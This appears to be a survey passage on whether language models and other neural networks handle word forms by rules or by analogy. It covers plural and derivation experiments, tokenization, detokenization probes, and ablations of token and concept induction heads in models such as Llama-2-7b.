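For the odd-sounding nouns, people used -(e)n more often and -s slightly more often. The network shifted toward -e, the ending of 73% of the real nouns that rhyme with the test items. Marcus and colleagues predicted in 1995 that networks would fail in this way, by extending the most frequent ending. But their own theory does little better, since speakers used -s, its supposed default, for only 6.4% of the nouns for which the theory predicts it.

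The network's failure is weak evidence that people have a separate rule. McCurdy and colleagues point to an earlier comparison by Hahn and Nakisa, in which a single-route model of German plurals based on similarity matched speakers better overall than a dual-route version with an added rule for -s. The network may also have been at a disadvantage because it learned one correct plural for each noun, while speakers disagree with one another. In a third of cases, speakers even rated another plural above the one they had just produced.

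### Why correct output cannot decide

A system that looks up irregular verbs in a list and adds -ed to everything else can produce "sang" and "walked", as well as "ricked" for the invented verb "rick". So can a single network, and so can a system that stores every verb it has encountered and treats a new verb like the stored verbs most similar to it. Perfect scores on real and invented verbs would therefore not distinguish the three systems.

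Errors are often just as ambiguous, since both sides can explain regularizations such as "throwed". Kirov and Cotterell acknowledge that they cannot say whether their network contains two separable paths, because its computations are opaque. Distinguishing the mechanisms requires either words for which they predict different outputs or experiments on the network's parts.

### Nouns in -ity and -ness

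In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied English nouns formed from adjectives with -ity, as in "availability", or -ness, as in "selfishness". Some adjective endings nearly determine the suffix. Adjectives in -able usually take -ity, and those in -ish take -ness. Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either.

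GPT-J is a language model with six billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so researchers could fit simpler models to the same words and check which one behaves like GPT-J. One of these was Albright and Hayes's rule learner, which builds its rules by merging individual word pairs such as "available" and "availability". For a new adjective, it applies the most reliable rule that fits.

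The other, the Generalized Context Model, works by analogy and has no rules. It keeps every adjective in memory and computes a total for each of the two endings,

S(ending) = Σ n × similarity(new adjective, stored adjective),

where the sum runs over all stored adjectives that take that ending. The ending with the larger total wins. In one version n is always 1, so each word counts once however common it is. In the other, n is the number of occurrences in the Pile. The researchers fitted the rule learner in both ways too.

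The test items were 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". Neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occur in the Pile. Hofmann and colleagues used 12 prompts to test whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to, say, "cormasivity" or "cormasiveness". The table shows how often, in percent, each simpler model made the same choice as GPT-J.

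| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The simpler models always make the same predictions for the two regular classes, so the results cannot favor any of them. For the variable classes, the analogy model that counts every occurrence fits GPT-J best. Its advantage over all the other models is statistically significant for -ous, but for -ive its advantage over the rule model that counts occurrences is not. Guessing would match GPT-J about half the time, so even the best model leaves much of GPT-J's behavior unexplained.

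The models form different nouns from the invented adjective "pepulative". Of the nouns formed from real adjectives in -lative, 88 end in -ity and 27 in -ness, and a rule for adjectives in -tive also gives -ity. But "manipulative" is a close neighbor, and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. The analogy model that counts occurrences therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

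This still leaves room for a two-route account in which GPT-J uses analogy for the variable classes and a rule for the regular ones. To test it, the researchers turned to real adjectives with ten different endings and selected nouns that occur in the Pile in only one of the two forms. They measured GPT-J's confidence as

log P(form in the Pile) − log P(other form).

GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times in its training data than about nouns that occurred ten times or fewer. This was true for all ten endings and every prompt. If a rule built "selfishness" afresh each time, the word's frequency in training should not matter. The effect was smallest for the most regular endings and grew as the division between -ity and -ness became more even. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles all ten endings by generalizing from stored examples, not by rule.

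The result is good evidence that GPT-J stores regular nouns, but the model could still use a rule for new words, just as people could store "walked" and still use a rule for new verbs. The confidence test used only nouns from the training text. For new adjectives in -ish, where such a rule would apply, rule-based and analogical accounts predict the same noun.

### Counting words and counting occurrences

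Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The analogy model that counts each word once matched the majority choice most often, for 76% of the adjectives in -ive and 64% of those in -ous. GPT-J matched the majority for 63% and 50%. GPT-4, a larger model, matched it for only 44% and 40%, although it was nearly perfect on the regular classes.

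People seem to generalize from how many different words follow a pattern, counting "manipulativeness" as one example of -ness however often it occurs. In GPT-J, it has far more weight than a rare noun. The comparison with GPT-4 is less certain because the researchers could not obtain its probabilities and had to prompt it to choose a noun. All the speakers also had college degrees, while much of the Pile is informal web writing.

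A second comparison concerned rare English words. People rate a word such as "precancellation" as fairly familiar even if they have hardly ever seen it, apparently because they recognize its parts. Among 2,835 rare words, people gave higher familiarity ratings to those that divide into a known word and affixes than to the rest, while GPT-J gave the divisible words slightly lower probabilities. Across the full list of 19,320 words, the number of occurrences accounted for 75% of the variation in GPT-J's log probabilities but only 37% of the variation in people's ratings. The comparison may overstate the difference between GPT-J and people, because a probability, unlike a familiarity rating, has to reflect how often a word occurs.

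### An irregular pattern in Spanish

Some Spanish verbs are irregular in a systematic way. The verb "poner" (to put) has the stem pon- in "pones" (you put) but pong- in "pongo" (I put), and pong- also appears in every form of the present subjunctive, such as "ponga" and "pongas". Linguists call these verbs L-shaped because the cells with the special stem form an L in a table of the verb's forms. About 7% of Spanish verbs follow this pattern, and neither sound nor meaning explains why the "I" form shares a stem with the subjunctive.

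In a 2015 experiment by Andrew Nevins and colleagues, 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of an invented verb, such as "llutes" (you) and "lluso" (I), and had to supply a third. Someone who applies the L-shaped pattern would use the stem of the "I" form, llus-, in the subjunctive. Only 33% of the answers had the L-shaped stem.

Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues gave the same task to small transformers they had trained on Spanish verbs for a 2025 study. L-shaped verbs made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the training verbs. The models produced the L-shaped stem in 49%, 44% and 43% of cases, respectively, which was more often than people did. Training on a larger share of L-shaped verbs did not raise the rate. The models got the whole word right in 19% to 25% of cases, compared with 22% for people.

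People preferred the regular alternative for every invented verb, whereas the models were almost evenly split. The researchers report that the models' preference for L-shaped forms grew with the share of such verbs in training. This trend appears when they average over the trained copies, but the averages over verbs are near zero for all three training sets. The models trained with 10% and 50% L-shaped verbs also used the L-shaped stem more when an invented verb sounded like a real L-shaped one. People showed no such significant effect, though there were only 749 human responses, compared with roughly 8,000 for each set of models.

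An overall score can also hide what a model has learned. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) compared five transformer designs. Each receives the letters or sounds of a verb along with grammatical labels, such as "first person" and "subjunctive". Two designs give the labels positions in the sequence, as if they were more sounds, while the other three treat the labels' position as irrelevant.

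When only 10% of the training verbs were L-shaped, the second group got 68–70% of forms right on real verbs outside the training set, compared with 53% and 59%. The table shows how often, in percent, people and these models used the expected stem for invented verbs.

| | All forms | "I" form | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 37 | 27–29 |
| Labels with positions | 48–49 | 47–50 | 47–50 |
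| Labels without positions | 43–44 | 0–4 | 79–88 |

The two groups of models have similar overall scores but behave quite differently. The models without label positions seem to have learned to use the special stem for the subjunctive, which misses the odd part of the pattern. People lean slightly the other way. But the invented verbs may have made the task unfair, because they alternate consonants, such as t and s, that do not alternate in real Spanish verbs. A model could have learned where the special stem belongs and still fail to produce it.

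### Invented plurals and an invented language

On simpler tasks, large language models do about as well as people. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models and 40 native speakers of each of four languages for the plurals of 30 invented nouns per language. The speakers were right 84.8% of the time in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. Four of the models, ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral, scored 100% in Spanish. BERT failed almost completely. The other models did not differ significantly from people overall, and they did better than people in English.

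The models' accuracy followed a language's number of speakers more closely than its grammatical complexity, which suggests that the amount of training text matters, though the comparison covers only four languages. The test is weak evidence about mechanisms. The researchers made the nouns by changing the first consonant of real ones, as in "rospital" and "bocket", so a model could get the right answer either by adding -s by rule or by copying "hospitals". The test also accepted only regular plurals, so "sungi" for "sungus" counted as an error.

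Testing with an invented language removes the influence of similar familiar words. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) adapts an experiment by Kathryn Schuler and colleagues in which learners see nine made-up nouns. In one condition, five nouns form their plural with -ka and four have endings of their own. In the other, only three nouns take -ka and six are exceptions, but the regular nouns appear often enough that most of the plurals learners see still end in -ka. Learners then form the plurals of six new nouns.

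Ma and Xu put the examples into short paragraphs in the prompt, so the models had to learn the pattern without any change to their weights. They ran two OpenAI models 15 times in each condition. The table shows the percentage of answers with -ka.

| | 5 regular, 4 exceptions | 3 regular, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of -ka in the examples | 75.5 | 59.2 |
| Adults | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| Children | 91.7 | 16.9 |
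| o3-mini | 75.6 | 56.7 |
| gpt-4o | 41.7 | 5.0 |

Children behaved as if they had a rule in the first condition but not in the second. Their results fit the linguist Charles Yang's proposal that learners stop extending a rule once its exceptions pass a certain threshold. Adults and o3-mini used -ka about as often as it appeared in the examples. Gpt-4o's use of -ka fell sharply between the conditions, as the children's did, but it was below half even in the first condition.

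One model thus followed the number of occurrences and the other the number of different nouns, which makes it hard to generalize from GPT-J to language models as a whole. The similarity between o3-mini and adults may also have little to do with inflection. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason explicitly, and when asked, it could name -ka as the regular ending in 17 of its 30 runs, while gpt-4o could not do so in any of its runs. With so few runs, the drop of 19 points for o3-mini was not statistically significant, so it may also respond to the number of exceptions to some extent.

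### Inside the models

No study appears to have found a double dissociation between regular and irregular inflection inside a language model.

The closest work is *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025), which traces the attention heads that GPT-2 uses to choose a verb form. Five of the heads, two in the first layer and three in the last, matter in every setting tested, and ablating such shared heads makes performance drop drastically. In the setting with irregular verbs, GPT-2 also uses heads in layers 7 and 9. Many of these reappear in a setting with complex sentences, but some overlap is expected because those sentences also contain irregular verbs. GPT-2 thus seems to use a common core of heads, with some extra heads for irregular verbs. Separate routes would also require heads that regular verbs need and irregular verbs do not.

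Other studies locate components for the past tense in general. *The Same But Different* (2024) identifies two heads in layer 19 of a language model that respond to past-tense contexts and suppress present-tense verbs. Some heads in layer 21 promote both past and present forms, but they influence the final output less. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) isolates a component for the past-tense relation and uses irregular verbs such as "hide" to measure how the model's predictions change without it. A component that signals past tense could serve both "walked" and "hid", whether or not the model then computes "walked" and retrieves "hid".

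*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses activation patching to score how much each attention head contributes to subject-verb agreement, then correlates the scores between languages. Researchers could use the same method to compare regular and irregular verbs within one language. A high correlation would favor a single system for both kinds of verb. If the correlation were low, researchers could use the scores to choose which heads to ablate.

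Results from Japanese suggest that an ablation experiment should not treat irregular verbs as one group. The Japanese past tense adds -ta, often with changes to the stem, and *When Irregularity Helps* (2026) describes a small class of irregular verbs such as "suru" (to do), which becomes "shita". In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), one irregular subtype made up less than 1% of the data but caused 30–43% of the networks' remaining errors, mostly on doubled consonants. Removing only this subtype from the training data improved generalization more than removing all the irregular verbs. An ablation that seems to damage irregular verbs as a class might therefore be damaging a few especially fragile ones.

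## How models read words that are split into pieces

Most networks trained on inflection receive a word as a string of sounds or letters. A large language model receives tokens, which a separate program, the tokenizer, produces before the model processes the text. "Walked" may reach the model as one token, with no sign that it contains "walk", or as several. In dual-route terms, tokenization is a first step in determining whether a word is retrieved whole or computed from its parts.

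### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters. It finds the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary and replaces the pair with the new unit throughout the sample. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, about 32,000 tokens for Llama-2-7b. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, ranks the pairs differently. As Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, explain, it joins the pair with the highest value of

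count(A followed by B) / (count(A) × count(B)),

which favors units that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest.

Common tokenization methods don't take meaning into account. They keep common words as single tokens and split rarer words into several, often missing the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020) compared the splits made by two tokenization methods with the morpheme boundaries in an English database. Both methods missed many of the boundaries, partly because many common words with several morphemes are single tokens and so aren't split.

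A bad split can be misleading about a word's meaning. A reader who has never seen "superbizarre" can recognize "super" and "bizarre" and work out that it means very strange. BERT's tokenizer makes "superb" the first piece, which suggests praise and leaves only "izarre" of the stem. It also makes "overseas" the first piece of "overseasoned".

Many tokenizers also distinguish pieces that start a word from pieces inside one. BERT has a token for "annoying" at the start of a word but not after a prefix, so "superannoying" becomes "super", "ann", "oy" and "ing". Lerner and Yvon (2025) found in *Unlike "Likely", "Unlike" is Unlikely* that this distinction makes large language models worse at forming new words with some affixes. The largest models partly overcame the problem, but only splitting at morpheme boundaries gave near-perfect accuracy.

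### BERT as a serial dual-route model

Hofmann and colleagues interpreted BERT as a serial dual-route model and distinguished three cases. "Realize" has its own token, so BERT stores its meaning in the token's vector. "Mobilize" is split into three tokens, "mob", "ili" and "ze", but it occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, which makes up most of BERT's training text. BERT could therefore have stored its meaning in the weights that process those tokens. "Templatize" has no token of its own and does not occur in Wikipedia, so BERT has to compute its meaning.

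If this is right, meaningful splits should help most with rare words. To test this, the researchers collected complex words from product reviews, scientific papers and Reddit, and labeled each word by the texts in which it occurred. "Superbizarre", for example, was labeled negative because it came mostly from bad reviews. They then trained BERT to predict the labels from the words alone, either with its standard splits or with splits into stems and affixes. Both versions used the same vocabulary. The table gives their F1 scores on unseen words, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.5. For the last column, the model's input included the stem but did not identify the affixes.

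| Source of the words | Label | Standard splits | Meaningful splits | Stem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative or positive | 0.624 | 0.639 | 0.573 |
| Scientific papers | Physics or computer science | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.697 |
| Reddit | Entertainment or discussion | 0.664 | 0.701 | 0.684 |

Meaningful splits gave slightly better results on all three sets. The task was hard, since people got only 71% to 78% of a sample of the words right. The choice of split made a large difference for some words. For example, BERT gave "overseasoned" an average probability of 0.22 of being negative with the standard split and 0.96 when it was split into "over" and "seasoned".

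As predicted, meaningful splits helped with rarer words, those that occurred up to 500 times, but above that the standard splits did as well or better. Hofmann and colleagues took this as strong evidence for two mechanisms, but a single network that gradually learns common sequences better than rare ones would show the same pattern. The nouns in -ity and -ness raised the same difficulty, since GPT-J's confidence in them grew with how often they occurred.

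### How the pieces become a word

Later research looked inside models to see how they combine the pieces into words, a process called detokenization. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-7b to identify the current token and its neighbors from the vector at one position. The probes did this well for most tokens in the early layers, but at the last token of a multi-token word, their accuracy for that token and those before it dropped sharply within the first few layers. The same happened at the end of names such as "Star Wars". The researchers suggested that a representation of the whole word or name replaces the information about its pieces.

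They used this effect to search for the model's implicit vocabulary, the sequences it treats as units. For each token in a sequence, they measured

P(correct token, from layer 1) − P(correct token, from layer 9),

where the probes supply the probabilities. A large drop for tokens inside the sequence raised its score, while a drop for tokens outside lowered it. In 500 Wikipedia articles the method found about 1,800 sequences, 45% of which were words or names with several tokens. But it found fewer than 2% of all such words in the articles, so it cannot serve as a list of what the model has stored. The loss of information about the pieces also does not show what takes its place.

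*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether the last token comes to represent the word. The researchers first made non-words by shuffling the tokens of real words, keeping initial tokens at the start and final tokens at the end. A probe that compared the last token's vector with its nearest neighbors distinguished words from non-words with 89% accuracy in the middle layers of Llama-2-7b. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last token, which suggests that the distinction depends on the complete word.

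The next experiment used words that have their own token and split them artificially, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model reassembles the word, the vector at "ts" should resemble the vector for the token "cats". In the best layer, the original word was the closest match to the last piece's vector in the whole vocabulary for more than 80% of the words. With typing errors instead of clean splits, the figure was about 40%.

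Words that never have their own token have no such vector for comparison, so the researchers took the vector at the word's last token and inserted it where the word would go in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the tokens of the original word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. About 23% of the words could not be recovered from any layer. The model may have no stored entry for them, or the repetition test may have failed to detect one.

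Kaplan and colleagues proposed that attention first gathers the pieces at the last token, and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an internal lexicon. When they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, recovery of artificially split words such as "eat" plus "ing" fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

### Looking up a word or building it

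Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, confirmed the roles of attention and the MLPs but disputed the idea of a lookup. They artificially split single-token words and measured how closely the final piece matched the intact word near the end of the model. The match was close for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but not for "error" split into "err" and "or".

Because the two words end in the same piece, any difference at that position must come from the first piece. The researchers patched the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) from the successful word into the failed one. Over many such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the two words. When the words shared their first piece instead, as "folder" and "food" do, patching attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer's MLP closed 53%. So attention carries information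 about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Attention and the MLP had these same roles in all twelve models tested.

To distinguish lookup from computation, Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the strength of the MLP's output from zero to normal. The match with the intact word improved smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95. They concluded that the MLP builds the word by a continuous transformation rather than retrieving a separate entry. But a smooth response does not rule out retrieval from memory, because a network can combine many partial matches. Kaplan and colleagues had already described their lexicon as "soft" in this sense.

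The meanings of the pieces also limit what computation can do. The pieces "po" and "or" don't suggest poverty, so the model must have learned that this particular pair means "poor". The steps may look like computation, but the result depends on stored knowledge of one word. By contrast, a model could in principle work out the meaning of "templatize" from "template" and -ize. Busigin and Pinter tested only words that have their own token, so their results do not show whether models use the same components for new words.

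Splits that preserve the stem are not always better. Llama-2-7b handled "ad" plus "vanced" well, but after "advance" plus "d" it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

### Telling words from non-words

People can usually tell at once that "sending" is a word and "monding" is not. Psychologists call this task lexical decision, and its results were one of the main arguments for a stored list of words in the debate about reading. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) gave language models 1,000 common and 1,000 rare words, each paired with a similar non-word. A model was correct if the real word had lower surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, averaged over its tokens or characters. The word followed only a space in one condition and appeared in a normal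 sentence in another. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Common, alone | Rare, alone | Common, in a sentence | Rare, in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Pythia, word pieces | 66.6 | 62.5 | 90.5 | 85.5 |
| Largest Pythia, word pieces | 87.8 | 81.6 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Largest Llama, word pieces | 83.6 | 68.6 | 92.7 | 81.1 |
| Largest Llama, characters | 99.0 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 94.7 |

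The researchers trained the two small Llama models on the same 10 million words, so these models offer the fairest comparison. The Pythia models had far more training text, but even the largest did worse on isolated words than the small character model. Most of this difference disappears when the words appear in sentences, because the context helps to predict the real word. But when the researchers put the words into unsuitable sentences, the character models remained far ahead on common words.

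The character models also learned to recognize words before they learned grammar, as children do, while the models with word pieces learned both at the same time.

The lexical decision test and Kaplan and colleagues' probe measure different things, which helps explain why these results seem to conflict with the probe's 89% accuracy. The probe used vectors taken after the model had processed the whole word. Surprisal depends on predictions the model makes before each piece, so a non-word made of common pieces can have low surprisal. The probed model, Llama-2-7b, is also much larger than those in the lexical decision test.

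A model can score highly without having stored the word, because real words also tend to contain more typical sequences of sounds. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, controlled for this in small BERT models trained on spelling or on speech sounds. The models chose correctly for 93–99% of words with a single token and 77–82% of words with several. But when the non-word had the more typical sound sequence, they scored 40–51%, at or below chance. Bunzeck and Zarrieß made their non-words with a tool that does not fully control for how typical the sequences are, so some of the character models' success may reflect better knowledge of English spelling patterns.

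People also find hints of meaning in non-words. In an Italian experiment, participants chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real word such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism). Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave the task to five large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models' choices matched those of individual people 49–59% of the time, mostly no better than chance. FastText, a much simpler model that represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences, reached 66%, although the experiment's designers had used fastText to select the items. Chen and colleagues suggest that a single split into tokens can hide letter sequences that people use, and note that most of the models were trained mainly on English text.

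### Experience and the choice of route

A tokenizer gives whole-word tokens mostly to common words. Similarly, research has found that people store regular forms such as "walked" whole once those forms are common enough. But people's memory for a word can strengthen with each encounter, while a tokenizer applies a cutoff fixed before the model's training begins. One word can therefore get its own token while another of almost equal frequency is split.

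Lesci and colleagues used this cutoff to measure the effect of having a token, by comparing sequences that narrowly made it into the vocabulary with similar ones that narrowly missed it. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, having its own token made a sequence up to 17 times more probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7.

Training can partly compensate for the splitting of a familiar word, because a model can learn to treat the pieces as a unit. Serial dual-route models assume that people first try to retrieve the whole word and compute its meaning from its parts only if retrieval fails. A language model reverses this order for a split word such as "mobilize", because it has to combine the pieces before it can retrieve anything about the whole word. If a word has its own token and retrieval fails, the model has no pieces from which to compute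 the meaning.

The tokenizer leaves some words whole and splits others, but the model doesn't necessarily process them with separate mechanisms. Researchers could test for separate mechanisms by looking for a double dissociation between familiar split words, such as "mobilize", and new ones with the same number of tokens, such as "templatize".

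## Copying text by token and by whole word

A language model can copy a word from its prompt one token at a time or as a single unit. Experiments on these two ways of copying provide the clearest evidence so far of separate routes inside a language model.

### How an induction head works

If a prompt contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" appears again later, the next token is likely to be "ax". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes how two kinds of attention head produce this prediction in a small transformer. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "ax" records that "w" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "w" attends to the position with this record and raises the probability of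 "ax", the token there. Once the model has produced "ax", the same steps lead to "wing".

The procedure works for any tokens, even random ones, because it does not depend on their meaning. Researchers first identified it in a model with two layers and no MLPs, and it is more complex in larger models. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a line of Shakespeare seven times in a row. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it, so these heads must use context beyond the current token.

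Copying token by token cannot easily explain how models translate words, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy a whole word at once. These heads would take their information from the word's last token, where the model assembles a representation of the word.

### Finding heads that copy words

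The "waxwing" experiment described earlier was part of the search for these heads. It tested whether one head's output, patched in just before "w", made "ax" more probable. For names with the tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the head's concept copying score is

average over names of [P(c₂ with the patch) − P(c₂ without the patch)].

To find ordinary induction heads, which they call token induction heads, they replaced the name with more random tokens r₁ … rₘ and measured the effect on the very next token. The token copying score is

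average over random strings of [P(r₁ with the patch) − P(r₁ without the patch)].

Both prompts in the concept test already end in c₁, so a head that carried information only about c₁ would give the model nothing new. A head that makes c₂ more probable might still carry several separate tokens rather than a word. To check, the researchers measured how much each head raised the probability of r₂, the second token of a random string. Some heads raised it, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for names. This suggests that the heads favor meaningful units, although the score does not measure whether they carry anything beyond the second token.

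Single heads also have tiny effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of c₂ by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, even though its score was about ten times the next highest. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but the main experiments remove or patch many heads together.

### Two sets of heads

Feucht and colleagues scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The top concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while the top token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The two sets overlapped little. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b.

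The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to the first piece, "window", and its concept heads to the last, "ane". To measure this more generally, the researchers calculated how much attention each head pays to the next token of a random string and to the last token of a name. In Llama-2-7b, the token copying score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the name. Both correlations were statistically significant in all four models, but they leave much of the variation between heads unexplained.

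### Removing each set

For the ablation experiments, the researchers gave the models numbered lists of ten words, followed by a second list that stopped just before the tenth item. In the translation task, the first list was in another language and the second in English. Other tasks asked for synonyms, antonyms or capitalized versions of the words. In two copying tasks, the second list repeated the first, which contained either English words or random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts.

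These tasks produced the double dissociation in Llama-2-7b, where copying nonsense depends on the token heads and translation depends on the concept heads. Synonyms and antonyms followed the same pattern as translation. The model could still copy ordinary English words after losing either set of heads, presumably because either set is enough.

Removing token heads also changed how the models copied whole sentences. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a literary sentence twice and had it continue. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. Without its top 32 token heads, it paraphrased the sentence, changing "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" to "I have caught myself many times borrowing". Llama-3-8b, also with token heads removed, rewrote a short Python loop as different code that does the same thing.

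The researchers removed 32 heads because removing many more stops the models from copying at all. The other three models did not preserve the meaning of the Python loop. When Llama-2-7b had to copy a list of words such as "hospital" and "unlucky", it wrote sentences containing them instead. The paraphrases are selected examples, so they show that some meaning can survive when exact copying fails, but not how often.

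### The comparison with deep dyslexia

Feucht and colleagues describe removing the token heads as "giving the model deep dyslexia". The model then keeps the meaning but loses the exact form, like a patient who reads CANARY as "parrot". Copying ordinary English resembles reading regular words such as "maid", which people can pronounce by either route.

But the model mostly errs by rearranging and shortening phrases. It only occasionally replaces a word with one of similar meaning, as it did with "cases" and "times".

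The tasks also differ. Someone who reads CANARY aloud has to produce sounds that are not on the page, either by retrieving them from long-term memory or by applying rules that link letters to sounds. A model that copies "waxwing" already has the word in its prompt. Its concept heads depend on stored knowledge, which earlier layers use to build a representation of the word, but the heads only move this representation to a new position. Token heads likewise move a token and do not apply a rule like the one that gives "zint" a pronunciation. Copying is closer to repeating a word one has just heard, which G.R., the patient with deep dyslexia, could do without trouble.

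Copying also has no irregular cases. Patients with surface dyslexia mispronounce exception words such as SEW, but a model that copies "sew" token by token gets it right. The ablations in Llama-2-7b show that different components have selective effects, as a claim of separate routes requires. The division is therefore between exact form and meaning, not between retrieving a form from long-term memory and computing it by rule.

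### Translation and function vector heads

If concept heads carry meanings, the model should be able to use their output when writing in another language. To test this, Feucht and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7b to translate a Spanish word, such as "niño" (child), into Italian, and separately to translate a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. They then patched the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first prompt into the second, and the model produced the Chinese word for "child". In *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) reports that this kind of switch succeeded almost 40% of the time, close to the model's normal accuracy in translating from Japanese to Chinese.

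The language of the answer depends partly on function vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. If a prompt contains pairs of opposites, for example, the output of these heads can make the model produce opposites in a new context. When the researchers patched this output from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. However, patching from a Spanish-Italian prompt into a Japanese-Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian.

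Removing either concept heads or function vector heads harms translation, so ablation alone would not have distinguished them. The two kinds also overlap, since the strongest concept head in each Llama model is also its strongest function vector head. Function vector heads and token induction heads are easier to tell apart. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing function vector heads did more harm to tasks that a model learns from a few examples, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the benefit of a long context.

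Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between meaning and language in *Translation Heads*, a study of whole sentences in 20 translation directions. They used two kinds of faulty prompt. The examples in one were correct translations into the wrong languages, and the examples in the other were unrelated sentences in the right language. For each kind, they looked for the heads that best restored the correct answer. In Gemma-3-12B, one of the models, the two sets of top heads had an overlap of only 0.13, where 1 means identical sets.

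*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. Patching one set of heads changed which shape the model named in 82.0% of cases but never changed the language. Patching 16 other heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases but never copied the shape. These results support the view that the models handle meaning and language separately, which is a different division from the one between words and tokens.

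### How separate the copying routes are

Every model that Feucht and colleagues tested has a few heads that rank among the top 64 for both kinds of copying. In Llama-2-7b, the head with the third-highest token copying score also attends to the ends of words. The researchers suggest that such heads copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

The top concept heads and token heads overlap more in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b than in the Llama models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also made it worse at copying nonsense. Removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. They note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens of text, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two routes may still be partly fused.

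The weaker separation for single-token words, mentioned earlier, suggests that token heads can help with translation if the word and the token coincide.

The labels "token head" and "concept head" also describe only part of what a head does. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended as the model processed novels, and sorted this attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. Only one head came close to performing a single operation. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for 23% of its attention, excluding attention to sink tokens, which heads attend to by default. Attention patterns alone do not show what a head contributes to the output, but they give little reason to expect that any head has only one function.

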